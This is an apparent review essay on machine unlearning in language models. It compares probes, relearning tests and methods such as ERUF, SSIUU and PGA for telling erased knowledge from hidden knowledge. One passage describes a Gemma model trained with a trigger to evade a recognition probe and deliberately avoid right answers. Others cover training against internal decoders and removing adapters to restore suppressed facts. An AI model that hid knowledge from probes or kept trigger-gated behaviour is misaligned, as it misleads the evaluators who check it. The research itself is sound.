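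A question's difficulty can also make a probe's results misleading. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that activations predicted whether unmodified models would answer correctly at most about 3 percentage points better than features of the prompt did. PIR avoids this problem by comparing options within one question, since the question's difficulty doesn't indicate which option is right.

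### Old function calls in code models

Programming libraries retire old functions, and developers may want a code model to stop suggesting them. *Suppression is not Deletion* introduces CodeUnlearn-Bench, a test suite that checks whether unlearning removes retired functions from a model. The researchers applied four unlearning methods to models with roughly 7 billion parameters. At every stage of unlearning, linear probes could distinguish retired from current functions as well as in the original model.

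The probe result shows that the model still distinguishes retired functions from current ones, but it is weak evidence that the model could still write the old code. A model has to tell the two apart to avoid one and use the other, so successful suppression would preserve the distinction the probe measures. The probe might also distinguish the functions by their names alone. Fine-tuning provides better evidence, since a small amount made the models produce the old functions again, in two model families and for two libraries.

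### A model that never saw the facts

In November, *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) provided the check missing from both September studies. Kaleem invented 156 people and gave each person one of 12 cities as a birthplace. Two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, learned the birthplaces of 108 people and were then made to forget 48 of them. Kaleem also retrained each model from its original state without those 48, as a true reference.

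For the opposite reference, Kaleem needed models that certainly still had the facts but no longer stated them, so Kaleem ran NPO on only the upper layers and froze the lower ones. Whatever the lower layers held about a birthplace must still be there, as with the frozen encoder in the toy network.

Direct questions could not distinguish these suppressed models from the retrained ones (AUROC 0.52 to 0.55, where 0.5 means no difference). A linear probe could, so Kaleem then applied it and several other tests to models treated with ordinary NPO and RMU. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen3 against the retrained reference.

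| Test | Upper layers only | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe at the last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
| Middle layers read through the output layer | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Gain from fine-tuning on other forgotten people | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 | 0.10–0.17 |

The disagreement between the September studies thus reappears within one experiment. A model treated with NPO or RMU looks much like one that was never taught the facts when tested with a linear probe, but not when tested by fine-tuning.

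The 0.76 for RMU in the second row is especially informative because that test needs no training, so it can't have learned the birthplaces. It uses the model's own output layer to convert middle-layer activations into token probabilities, as Rana did with forbidden words. The linear probe was tested on people outside its training data, so it couldn't have learned their birthplaces either, but it didn't detect this trace at all.

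The last row uses only the model's output probabilities. An AUROC near zero means the unlearned models gave the right city a lower probability than the retrained model did. After RMU, the right city was typically about 3,000 times less likely than in the retrained model, and after NPO the gap was far larger. This suggests that the unlearned models still hold some information about the right answer, because someone who has never heard of a person has no reason to rule out that person's birthplace.

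Some of this was general damage, since NPO also lowered the probability of the right city for people that no model had learned about. But the drop was larger for the forgotten people, and the difference was statistically clear for every unlearned model. The test takes little compute once a retrained reference exists, but producing that reference for a commercial model takes a lot.

Kaleem's models are tiny by current standards, and each fact is one city. At first, NPO could not make Qwen3 forget enough without exceeding the limit on general damage, so Kaleem ran it again with a looser limit. Only one of the three new runs also met the original limit. The experiment can't establish how much knowledge survives in a large model, but it shows that a linear probe's score can fall to the level of a never-taught model while other tests still detect a difference.

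### Making a model choose

A tester without access to the model's activations can still make it choose between answers. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes unlearning from *obfuscation*, in which training adds false information that competes with the truth. One obfuscation method, WHP+, builds on the Harry Potter experiment. It takes passages about other people, replaces their names with the target's, and trains the model on the result.

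The researchers made Llama-3.1-8B forget ten people from Wikipedia, two at a time, including the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach. They compared WHP+ with their own method, DF-MCQ, which trains the model to give every option the same probability in multiple-choice questions about a person it is meant to forget.

| Test | Original | WHP+ | DF-MCQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused open questions | 0% | 9% | 93% |
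| Said yes to the right answer | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| Said yes to wrong answers not used in training | 48% | 100% | 66% |
| Accuracy with five options (chance 20%) | 74% | 37% | 19% |

After WHP+, the model answered yes to every suggestion about the person, so its 100% score on the right answers is no evidence that it still recognised them. The five-option test is more useful, and the model did clearly better than chance on it. But the results varied a lot between people. Accuracy fell from 100% to 18% for one pair and rose from 49% to 72% for another.

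DF-MCQ scores almost perfectly on the five-option test, but it was trained on that format. Its refusals are not very surprising either, because the researchers adjusted the learning rate until the model said it had no information about the person. The yes-or-no questions are a fairer test. The model still said yes somewhat more often to right answers than to wrong ones, but only 23 questions were about right answers, so the gap could be due to chance.

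Sun and colleagues define successful unlearning as matching the uncertainty of a model trained without the fact, but they did not train such a model. It would probably not give every option equal probability. For example, it might favour a German town as the birthplace of someone called Wilhelm Wattenbach, because names can suggest nationalities, as Sun and colleagues note. DF-MCQ reached an entropy of 1.61, the maximum for five options, so its answers may be more uncertain than those of a model trained without the fact.

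### A preference behind the refusal

Forced choices are particularly useful for a model that refuses everything. In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) took models that accept pictures as well as text, taught them facts about invented people with photographs, then tried to make them forget some of those people. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B on 120 four-option questions. In the last column, the researchers made the model choose a letter.

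| Treatment | Exact refusals | Accuracy with a forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 64% |
| A prompt to reply "I don't know" | 100% | 43% |
| Steering the activations towards refusal | 93% | 46% |
| FASD, the researchers' own method | 70% | 16% |

The prompt and the steering hid almost every answer from an ordinary user, but the model still picked the right option far more often than the 25% expected from guessing. Neither treatment changed the weights, so the model must still have had all its original knowledge. The drop from 64% to about 45% therefore measures how much a forced-choice test can underestimate what a model knows.

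FASD tries to make a model forget and then admit that it doesn't know. One part of the training lowers the probability of the words that contain the answer, and another trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that is told in its prompt that it doesn't know the person. Without the first part, forced-choice accuracy was 50%, which fits the idea that refusal can hide knowledge. But without the refusal training it was 58%, so lowering the probability of the answer did very little by itself. The two parts seem to depend on each other more than the word "decoupling" suggests.

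An accuracy of 16% is below chance, which could mean that the model had learned to avoid the right answer. To check this, Chen and colleagues ranked the four options by probability. The right one came first 19 times, second 36 times, third 36 times and fourth 29 times, so an attacker who always chose the least likely option would do no better than guessing. When the researchers moved each option through all four positions, accuracy was 28%, close to chance.

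They conclude that the preference for the right answer is really gone under these tests, but their own main results give a reason to doubt this. On another set of questions about the same forgotten people, with reworded text and altered photographs, the model still chose the right option 40% of the time, compared with 61% before unlearning. Its free-text answers to these questions scored almost as high as before on word overlap with the correct answers (0.329, compared with 0.354).

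Rewording the questions but keeping the same photographs left accuracy at about 4%, so the new photographs probably made the difference. FASD may have broken the link between a particular picture and the facts but left other ways to reach them. Suppression worked better in the smaller 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 7.5% on the altered multiple-choice questions, but its free-text answers also stayed as close to the correct ones as before.

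### Training against the decoder

If a decoder can find what remains, a developer can train the model to defeat it. Reisizadeh and colleagues do this with Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression (PARS), one of several methods that train against an internal readout. While the decoders at several layers learn to extract the forgotten text, the model learns to make their task harder:

minimise L_forget + α · L_retain − (β / number of probed layers) · L_decoders

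L_decoders is the decoders' prediction error, summed over the chosen layers. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as this error grows. The researchers used NPO for L_forget, so comparing PARS with plain NPO shows roughly what the decoders add. Lower scores are better.

| Test | Original | NPO | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, one answer per question | 26.7 | 18.6 | 13.0 |
| TOFU, worst leak in 64 samples | 84.3 | 75.9 | 73.7 |
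| TOFU, after relearning | – | 20.4 | 20.4 |
| MUSE, article text after relearning | – | 41.5 | 26.8 |
| MUSE, facts after relearning | – | 50.1 | 45.3 |

PARS clearly made the news articles harder to relearn, but on TOFU it resisted relearning no better than NPO. Someone who asked for 64 answers would get nearly as much information from the PARS model as from the original. The paper's text reports larger gains than its tables show. The text gives reductions of 61% and 19% on the two MUSE relearning tests compared with SAM, a version of NPO designed to resist relearning, but the scores in the tables work out to 35% and 10%.

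A method like this also makes its own probe a less reliable test. Dingeto trained a version of Gemma to answer correctly when given a trigger and wrongly otherwise, and to keep PIR from detecting that it recognised the right answer. Without the trigger, recognition fell to 0.34, against a baseline of 0.31. A stronger linear probe and a nonlinear one that read several layers were no better at detecting it.

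This model would appear to have lost the knowledge by the standard Dingeto applied to RMU. But it still answered 71% of the questions correctly with the trigger. Without the trigger, it chose the right option only 11% of the time, less than half the rate of random guessing, so it must still have been working out the answer to avoid it.

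## Training against the internal trace of a person or concept

Dingeto's evasive version of Gemma got past a recognition probe but retained the answers. Training against a readout might remove more knowledge if the readout captures something the model's answers depend on. If everything a model outputs about a person depends on one pattern in its activations, weakening that pattern should make both the name and the facts harder to produce.

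### A signature for each person

The Entity Representation Unlearning Framework (ERUF), originally called KIF, is the most ambitious attempt. Its tests on real people use 5,824 prompts built from 604 Wikipedia and Wikidata facts about ten musicians and the band Queen. Some prompts ask for a fact, some ask the model to confirm one, and some contain a false statement.

While the model reads the prompts, software records the activations in its feed-forward blocks and averages them over the tokens. The software compares prompts about one person with artificial negative examples to find that person's *signature*, a unit vector *v*. The reading for a new prompt with activations *x* is v · x.

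Suppose activations had only two numbers and Edda Morvane's signature was (0.6, 0.8). A question about her gives activations of (5, 10), so the reading is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. Subtracting 11 times the signature leaves (−1.6, 1.2), whose reading is zero. ERUF's developers use this subtraction to look for weaker signatures in what remains.

ERUF next builds a *capsule*, which stores the signature and suppresses activations along it in chosen layers. A soft gate turns on the suppression when the reading is around three standard deviations above normal, so most other questions should pass through almost unchanged.

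The final step trains small LoRA weights to reproduce the capsule's effect without the capsule. This training also works directly on the output. One penalty lowers the probability of facts about the person, and another lowers the probability of up to 12 tokens from the person's name. Other terms keep the model close to its old behaviour on about 800 harmless prompts.

### Results without the name

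On TOFU, ERUF trained Llama-2-7B to forget 20 of the 200 invented authors. Its forget quality was 0.99, compared with 0.45 for SimNPO and 0.29 for NPO, and its score on other material matched the retrained model's (0.62). These results come from a single run, and all three methods exceed the usual threshold of 0.05. Forget quality depends only on output probabilities, so it can't show what changed inside the model.

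The strongest evidence for ERUF comes from prompts that avoid the person's usual name, such as a request for public facts that would identify a Detroit rapper associated with Slim Shady. On these prompts, ERUF reduced the share of Llama-3.1-8B's replies that named the person from 31.1% to 7.0%, a drop of 77.4%. It also reduced related keywords by 73.8% and the probability of related tokens by 72.7%. Blocking only the name would be unlikely to reduce the keywords.

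The developers also ran 1,474 prompts that included other languages, staged conversations and pressure to answer. They counted the person as recovered if a reply gave the name or contained at least 15% of the keywords, or if the model assigned a probability of at least 2% to related tokens. The recovery rate fell from 63.89% to 20.15%.

Without a model that never learned about these people to compare against, it is hard to say how much of that 20% is surviving knowledge. Some prompts use partial names such as "T. Swift", so a reply that only repeats the prompt might count as a recovery.

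### Surface leakage and internal traces

The ERUF paper uses two main metrics to separate erasure from hiding. *SMR* measures surface leakage, the share of replies that still give the person away. *EL10*, or early-step extraction likelihood, measures how likely the model is to produce words linked to the person at the start of a reply, even if it doesn't produce them. The paper reports EL10 as a ratio to its value before unlearning, so 0.06 means a drop of 94%. It treats a low SMR with a ratio above 1 as a sign of hidden knowledge.

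On Llama and Mistral models, SMR was zero and the EL10 ratio was below 0.07. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had an SMR of 3.33% but an EL10 ratio of 11, so it rarely named the person even though the related words had become more likely. The developers attribute this to how reasoning models store knowledge. But changing only the capsule's gate produces similar jumps on Llama:

| Gate setting, seed | SMR | EL10 ratio | Signature separation, before → after |
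|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative, 23 | 6.67% | 10.40 | 0.817 → 0.572 |
| Conservative, 42 | 0% | 1.96 | 0.817 → 0.680 |
| Default, 23 | 0% | 0.062 | 0.817 → 0.595 |
| Default, 42 | 3.33% | 0.057 | 0.819 → 0.672 |
| Aggressive, 23 | 0% | 14.92 | 0.819 → 0.470 |
| Aggressive, 42 | 3.33% | 4.27 | 0.819 → 0.672 |

The last column shows how well the activations separate the person from other subjects, as an effect size in standard deviations. It is the most direct internal measure in the table, and under the default setting it fell by only 18% to 27%. The EL10 ratio, which the developers treat as internal, varied more than 200-fold while the separation changed much less. EL10 measures how likely the model is to produce certain words, which is a property of its output, so a low EL10 is weak evidence that the internal trace has gone.

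When measured over 30 steps instead of the first few, the probability of words linked to the person fell by only 31%, so ERUF may mostly be changing how answers begin.

In another experiment, the developers made a model forget five people and then five more. The first five stayed forgotten after the second round. But the first round had already made the model name some of the second five less often, before it was trained to forget them. Its SMR fell from 83% to 33% for Angelina Jolie and from 83% to 50% for Gordon Ramsay. ERUF may therefore work partly by making the model less likely to name famous people in general.

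### Making a famous name unfamiliar

Anthropic's example of Michael Jordan and the unknown "Michael Batkin" suggests a different target, the model's recognition of a name. In *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) trained models to react to a famous name as they would to an unknown one.

They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of numbers called latents, most of which are zero for any one input. For each latent, they calculated the share of known names that activate it minus the share of unknown names that do. A latent active for 90% of known names and 20% of unknown ones scores 0.7. They called latents that scored above 0.4 *known latents* and those that scored below −0.4 *unknown latents*.

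Training then minimises

L = Σ over known latents of max(z + 1, 0) + Σ over unknown latents of max(1 − z, 0)

where *z* is a latent's value before the autoencoder sets small values to zero. Suppose "Stephen King" gives 2.3 on a known latent and −0.5 on an unknown one. The loss is 3.3 + 1.5 = 4.8, and it reaches zero once the known latent is at −1 or lower and the unknown one is at 1 or higher. Gradient ascent has no such stopping point.

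The table shows accuracy on 100 people from RWKU after training Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers stopped each method before accuracy on other subjects fell by more than 10%.

| Method | Blanks | Questions | Adversarial prompts | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 80.7% | 80.3% | 82.4% | 83.9% |
| Gradient ascent, end of name | 71.2% | 66.7% | 58.6% | 83.8% |
| RMU, end of name | 56.9% | 49.4% | 64.5% | 83.8% |
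| Sparse autoencoder | 46.2% | 37.9% | 56.3% | 83.5% |

The new method makes the model forget the most, but the model still answers nearly half of the questions about the targets. On Gemma-2-9B, average accuracy fell from 80.1% to 57.1%.

Yamashita and colleagues converted the activations at the end of the name into the 50 most likely tokens and counted those related to the person. Gradient ascent barely changed this count, while their method reduced it substantially, especially in the middle and later layers. Training did not target this count directly, so it is better evidence than the latents themselves. But they ran this test on models trained either until every answer was wrong or for the full 200 epochs. The models whose counts fell substantially are therefore not the ones that the table shows keeping their other knowledge.

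The method also acts only on the last token of the name. Suppose a developer used it on Edda Morvane. When asked where Morvane grew up, the model might answer "I don't know", as it would for an unfamiliar name. But the question "Who wrote *The Tin Orchard*?" doesn't contain her name, so making the name unfamiliar can't block the answer until the model has already produced it. The model could answer "Edda Morvane" and then, when asked who she is, answer "I don't know". The facts stored with the book, the valley or her school could also survive.

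Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge that copying a model's reaction to unknown names is not the same as retraining it without the person.

### Neurons that push an answer down

A lower probability for a fact can come from weaker support for it or stronger opposition to it. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, measured the two separately. For a neuron with activation *h*, the influence on the probability P of an answer is

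A = h × ∂P/∂h

The second factor is how fast P changes as the neuron's activation rises. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and a slope of 0.1, its influence is +0.2. Erasing the knowledge should shrink that influence. A model could instead leave it at +0.2 and develop another neuron with an influence of −0.18, which almost cancels it. The researchers call neurons that newly push the answer down *spurious unlearning neurons*.

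They made a three-billion-parameter Llama model forget facts about celebrities from FaithUn, a data set by some of the same researchers. With most methods, negative influence grew more than positive influence shrank. The new negative influence appeared mainly in the query and key parts of the attention blocks, which control how information moves between tokens.

Their remedy, SSIUU, adds a penalty to *gradient difference*, a method that combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set:

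L = L_gradient difference + λ · Σ (A_now − A_previous)²

The sum covers only parameters with negative influence, so increasing opposition raises the penalty. This pushes training toward weakening the support instead. But the penalty compares each step only with the one before, so it slows the growth of opposition without limiting its total.

The researchers then trained the altered models further, either on 10% of the forget set or on unrelated instructions, and tested them on the remaining forgotten questions. FaithUn scores measure accuracy on questions the model got wrong after unlearning. TOFU scores measure word overlap, which was between 14% and 20% before this training.

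| Method | FaithUn, after 10% of forget set | FaithUn, after unrelated instructions | TOFU, after 10% of forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4% | 16.7% | 48.7% |
| Gradient difference | 48.1% | 33.3% | 45.4% |
| NPO | 18.3% | 18.6% | – |
| RMU | 52.6% | 14.3% | 88.0% |
| SSIUU | 14.8% | 13.3% | 31.8% |

SSIUU clearly improves on the method it builds on. Its lead over NPO on FaithUn is too small to mean much, because the forget set has only about 33 questions. Each question has three options, so guessing at random would give a score of about a third. The scores of 48% and above suggest that knowledge returned, but the 33.3% could be the result of guessing.

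Yang and colleagues also measured how often the right answer was more likely than a random wrong one in the model's middle layers. After training with gradient difference, this happened only about 20% of the time in some later layers, far below the 50% expected if the model didn't know the answer. After SSIUU, the figure was close to 50%. This agrees with the retraining result and doesn't use the influence measure, so it is the best evidence that SSIUU does more than improve its own target score.

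### A probe that reads backwards

A readout can also disappear while the model's behaviour hardly changes. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) collected texts that the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70M had memorised, such as software licences, and wrote a paraphrase of each that the model had not memorised. They trained a probe to tell memorised texts from paraphrases using all the texts but one, then tested it on the one left out, so the probe couldn't succeed by learning particular wordings.

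Removing the probe's direction from one layer reduced the probe's advantage over a control comparison from 0.643 to 0.161. But the model still recited the texts, and the probability of each token fell by at most 11%. Removing what a probe detects can therefore leave the knowledge in place. The probe also measures something besides memory, since an untrained network showed more than half of the average advantage.

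Their training method, probe-geometry alignment (PGA), penalises the difference between memorised and paraphrased text along the probe's direction *w*:

penalty = λ · average of (w · [h_memorised − h_paraphrase])²

They refit *w* regularly during training. This made the memorised tokens about 26 times less likely on average, with a modest loss of general ability. But a new probe then misclassified every text it had not seen. Reversing all its answers gives an accuracy of 1.000, so its accuracy of 0.000 does not show complete erasure. Rupa and Andy therefore recommend reporting the higher of the accuracy and 1 minus the accuracy.

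| Model after alignment | Raw accuracy | Corrected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 0.189 | 0.811 |
| Pythia-70M, average of four runs | 0.107 | 0.893 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.061 | 0.939 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.417 | 0.583 |

They conclude that alignment reversed the reading and left the information intact. The testing procedure could also produce this pattern. Suppose there are three pairs of texts, and the memorised text scores 1 higher in two pairs and 2 lower in the third, so the average difference is zero. A probe trained on the first two pairs learns that memorised texts score higher, which is wrong for the third. A probe trained on the third pair and either of the others learns that memorised texts score lower, which is wrong for the remaining pair. All three tests fail, so the corrected accuracy is perfect, although no single rule fits all three pairs.

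PGA pushes these differences towards zero, so some of the reversal may come from this effect. With seven texts, the best corrected score across five layers can also reach 0.929 by chance about one time in twenty. A high corrected score therefore doesn't prove that the memory survived, although a raw score far below 0.5 is not evidence of erasure.

PGA trained on the activations at the last token. When Rupa and Andy averaged the activations over all tokens, a new linear probe scored 0.914 to 0.955 in the middle layers. Training on the averages reduced the linear probe's score to 0.548 at layer 3, but a nonlinear classifier still scored 0.789 there. The same objection applies to training against ERUF's signature or the latents at the end of a name, since the model could still hold the information at other positions or in other directions.

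Results on TOFU's invented authors may also not carry over to real people, because a model learns about those authors through fine-tuning, while Beyoncé's songs appear throughout its pretraining data. A probe trained on texts that Pythia-70M had memorised in pretraining scored about 0.50 on a text that researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning.

### Tests beyond the training target

| Method | What training changes directly | Other tests | Further training |
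|---|---|---|---|
| ERUF | Signatures, facts and names | Clues, aliases and other languages; retrained outputs on TOFU | Only a second round of unlearning |
| Sparse autoencoder | Latents at the end of the name | RWKU questions; related words at the end of the name | None reported |
| SSIUU | Output probabilities and the growth of opposition | Right and wrong answers in middle layers | Yes |
| PGA | One direction per layer | New probes, including at other token positions | None reported |

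ERUF has been tested on the widest range of questions, while SSIUU has the best evidence of resistance to further training. ERUF still lacks Kaleem's comparison, which would apply the same internal readouts to a model retrained without data about the person.

### Detaching ERUF's weights

Anyone can switch off ERUF's added weights if a developer distributes them separately, as with the LoRA weights in the Bruce Lee experiment. The altered model uses W + 2BA in place of each matrix W that ERUF changes, where B and A are narrow matrices. In Llama-3.1-8B, a typical W has about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A have 32,768 in total.

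A developer can merge the adapter BA into the weights W before releasing the model, so that users can't simply detach it. Anyone with a copy of BA could still subtract it, and anyone can download the original version of an open-weight model like Llama. If a company keeps all the weights on its own servers, users can't remove the adapter.

Even a merged model may still hold the facts. ERUF's added weights change only the query, value and output matrices in the attention blocks. The feed-forward weights stay unchanged, although ERUF finds its signatures in the feed-forward blocks and earlier research cited by Rupa and Andy traces much factual recall to them. ERUF might therefore stop attention from using facts that the feed-forward weights still hold, which would resemble the new opposition that Yang and colleagues found in attention. Applying their influence measure to a model before and after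 ERUF would show whether support for the facts had fallen or opposition had grown.

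## How quickly suppressed knowledge returns with further training

Further training can bring back facts that a method such as ERUF has left in the weights, but it is a fair test of whether the facts remained only if the training text doesn't supply the answers. Lynch and colleagues retrained the altered Harry Potter model on sentences from the books, so they couldn't be sure that the text hadn't supplied the answers.

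### Retraining on some facts and asking about others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem. They make a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, which they split at random into two groups, T and V. Then they retrain the model on T and ask it about V. Learning T shouldn't help the model guess V, so if it can answer questions about V again, those facts were probably still in its weights after unlearning.

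Their definition of removal is strict. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If unlearning really removes that fact, the altered weights should give no clue whether the model had originally learned 1948 or 1949. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning procedure and I is mutual information. Nobody can calculate this for billions of weights, so accuracy on V after retraining serves as a substitute.

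Suppose a developer teaches a model the birth years of 1,000 invented novelists, including Edda Morvane, then tries two unlearning methods on separate copies of the model, each targeting all 1,000 birth years. A tester retrains each copy on 800 of the birth years and asks four-option multiple-choice questions about the other 200. The tester does the same with the model from before unlearning and with a model that never learned any of the birth years. The scores below are invented.

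| Model | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 95% |
| Method A | 28% | 82% |
| Method B | 26% | 33% |
| Never taught | 25% | 30% |

The never-taught model gains five points because retraining teaches it something general, perhaps that most of the novelists were born between 1920 and 1970. Method A's model ends up 52 points above it, out of a possible 65. About 80% of the knowledge came back, so method A had hidden the birth years. Method B's model ends up only three points above the never-taught model, which could easily be chance on 200 questions, so method B may have erased the birth years.

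### Four sets of facts

Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with four sets of facts:

- the years of major events in the 20th century
- exam questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, grouped into subjects that share little information
- WMDP's hazardous questions, after removing those that overlapped
- "random birthdays", which pair invented names with random birth years

The model learned the first three sets of facts during pretraining, but the researchers taught it the birthdays by fine-tuning. For each set, they retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157. They compared gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, using settings that lowered accuracy on other material by no more than 5%.

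Retraining restored most of the lost accuracy on all three pretrained sets, including the hazardous one. Deeb and Roger report a *recovery rate* of at least 88% for every method. This rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Even when they made RMU so strong that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, retraining restored most of the answers about historical dates.

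The recovery rate includes correct guesses, so it somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62% after further training. Subtracting the 25% expected from guessing from both scores lowers the recovery rate to about 81%.

A more serious weakness is that nobody has a version of Llama that never learned these historical dates. One example question asks when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain. A model that had lost this date could still work it out if it knew that Franco died in 1975. Inference seems unlikely to explain the recovery across three such different sets, but the pretrained results lack the control that would rule it out.

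### The birthdays that did not come back

In an early version of the preprint, further training recovered the birthdays as well. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger found that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. When they replaced the duplicates, the recovery rate fell below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers, but stayed high for RMU.

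A recovery rate of 35% may mean that almost none of the knowledge remained, rather than a third of it. When the researchers retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, its best score was 31.2%. If the original model scored close to 100%, which seems likely after fine-tuning, the untaught model's recovery rate would also be about 31%.

The same retraining test can detect birthdays that are known to remain in a model. Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. They then froze those layers and ran gradient difference on the second half, so the birthdays had to remain in the first. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays targeted for removal and was 82% on those the model was supposed to keep. Retraining raised accuracy on the targeted birthdays to 83%.

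This makes the failure to recover the ordinary birthdays fairly good evidence of erasure, but not proof. A method might hide each fact in a different part of the model, and then retraining the model on some of them wouldn't uncover the rest. The test can also miss hidden knowledge if the tester tries too few training settings. Deeb and Roger recovered the knowledge of a model built to resist fine-tuning only after searching through many learning rates and training lengths.

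RMU's high recovery rate fits Kaleem's later experiment with invented birthplaces. After further training, the RMU model differed from a model never taught the birthplaces much more clearly than the NPO model did. Facts added by fine-tuning can apparently be erased, but success depends on the method.

### Pretrained facts against fine-tuned facts

Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. But the birthdays they used also differ from the historical dates in other ways, since the birthdays are random and no other text mentions them.

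Other researchers have compared pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge more directly. *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) compared celebrities Llama 2 had learned about in pretraining with invented people it learned about in fine-tuning, using the same number of questions for each person. Knowledge of the invented people was more vulnerable to unlearning. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, found the same in two models that accept images. They matched real faces with invented people, and real landmarks with fictitious ones. Under NPO, the fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first pass through the data, while the pretrained knowledge faded much more slowly.

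Chew and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. A fact added by fine-tuning can always be removed without any other loss, because the developer can go back to the weights from before the fine-tuning. For a pretrained fact there are no such weights to go back to. Under their assumptions, forgetting it must cost some other knowledge:

loss of other knowledge ≥ μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K > 0

Here γ is how far the target's score must fall, and the other symbols are constants that depend on the model and the data. The first half of the argument shows that a clean solution exists for fine-tuned facts, but not that NPO or gradient ascent will find it.

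In these comparisons, the pretrained and fine-tuned facts were about different things. Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) used the same facts for both in *Anatomy of Unlearning*. They collected 28,600 facts that Llama-3.1-8B already knew and fine-tuned a second copy of the model on all of them. Then they trained both copies to forget some facts about cities. The table shows what gradient ascent did to the most popular ones.

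| Model | Word overlap with the right answer | Accuracy according to an AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 0.77 → 0.92 | 0.92 → 0.80 |
| Fine-tuned on the same facts | 0.94 → 0.21 | 0.86 → 0.26 |

Borisiuk and colleagues conclude from the word overlap that the pretrained model got better at the facts it was meant to forget. The judge's scores suggest the opposite, so the model may just have started phrasing its answers more like the reference. But the two models differ greatly on both measures.

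It's less clear that this contrast depends on where the facts came from. The fine-tuned model had also learned them in pretraining, so undoing the fine-tuning should only have returned it to the pretrained model's level, but it fell far below that. Perhaps fine-tuning gave all the answers a common form that was easy to suppress. The main experiments don't include a relearning test, so they can't show whether either model lost the facts.

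How the training text presents a fact also affects how well the fact can be unlearned. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) taught models about invented people and varied only the wording. Facts learned in three phrasings were harder to unlearn than facts learned in one. When a paragraph mixed facts to forget with facts to keep, unlearning usually removed both at about the same rate. Putting each fact in its own sentence reduced this problem.

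This may partly explain why pretrained facts are so hard to remove, since web pages repeat famous facts in many phrasings and mix them with other facts. But Wu and colleagues tested only fine-tuned models and left pretraining to future work. If they are right, TOFU's tidy question-and-answer pairs are close to the easiest case for an unlearning method.

### Bringing back Hermione

Even in that easy case, forgotten names can return. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested this with Hermione Granger's name. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on text from the novels, trivia questions and fan discussions, then made it forget this material using Eldan and Russinovich's method, which relies on generic replacement words. They then retrained it on excerpts from the same material, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger".

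One test question was which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves. The model answered "Hermione Granger" before unlearning and "Emily" afterward. After retraining on text that never mentions Hermione's name, it answered "Hermione Granger" again.

A similar test used Phi-1.5 and the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. One of them, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, wrote *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*. After gradient ascent, the model gave the second book's title as "Tensor Law". After retraining on questions that mentioned only the first book, it gave the correct title, *Le Petit Sultan*, again.

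In both tests, the missing name returned in more than 70% of cases if the unlearning had been light. Longer unlearning made recovery harder. More retraining didn't always raise the success rate, which on TOFU fell after about 40 steps.

Hu and colleagues attribute the recovery to links the model learns between names that often occur together in its training data, so that retraining it on "Harry" and "Ron" also brings back "Hermione". They found support for this in a simplified experiment, where a stronger correlation between two keywords made it easier to recover one by retraining on the other.

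### The form of the sentence

A later study, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026), disputes this explanation. It argues that the most important factor is whether the retraining text has the same sentence form as the forgotten text, rather than the same topic.

On an earlier benchmark, BLUR, training on text about a closely related subject had restored the most knowledge. But BLUR's sets of text differed in size, so the models had trained for different numbers of steps. When a later study used equal numbers of steps and counted each model's best score during training, most of the advantage disappeared. Even "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin placeholder text, restored about as much knowledge of Harry Potter as text about Harry did.

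Their main experiment separated the effect of the retraining questions' subject from the effect of their form. They made Llama 2 forget ten TOFU authors and tested it on questions that gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. They then retrained it either on questions that asked for other facts about the same authors or on questions that asked for full names in the same way but about different authors. The table shows how often the forgotten names came back.

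| Retraining steps | Same authors, other questions | Other authors, name questions | Never-taught model, either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% | 0% |

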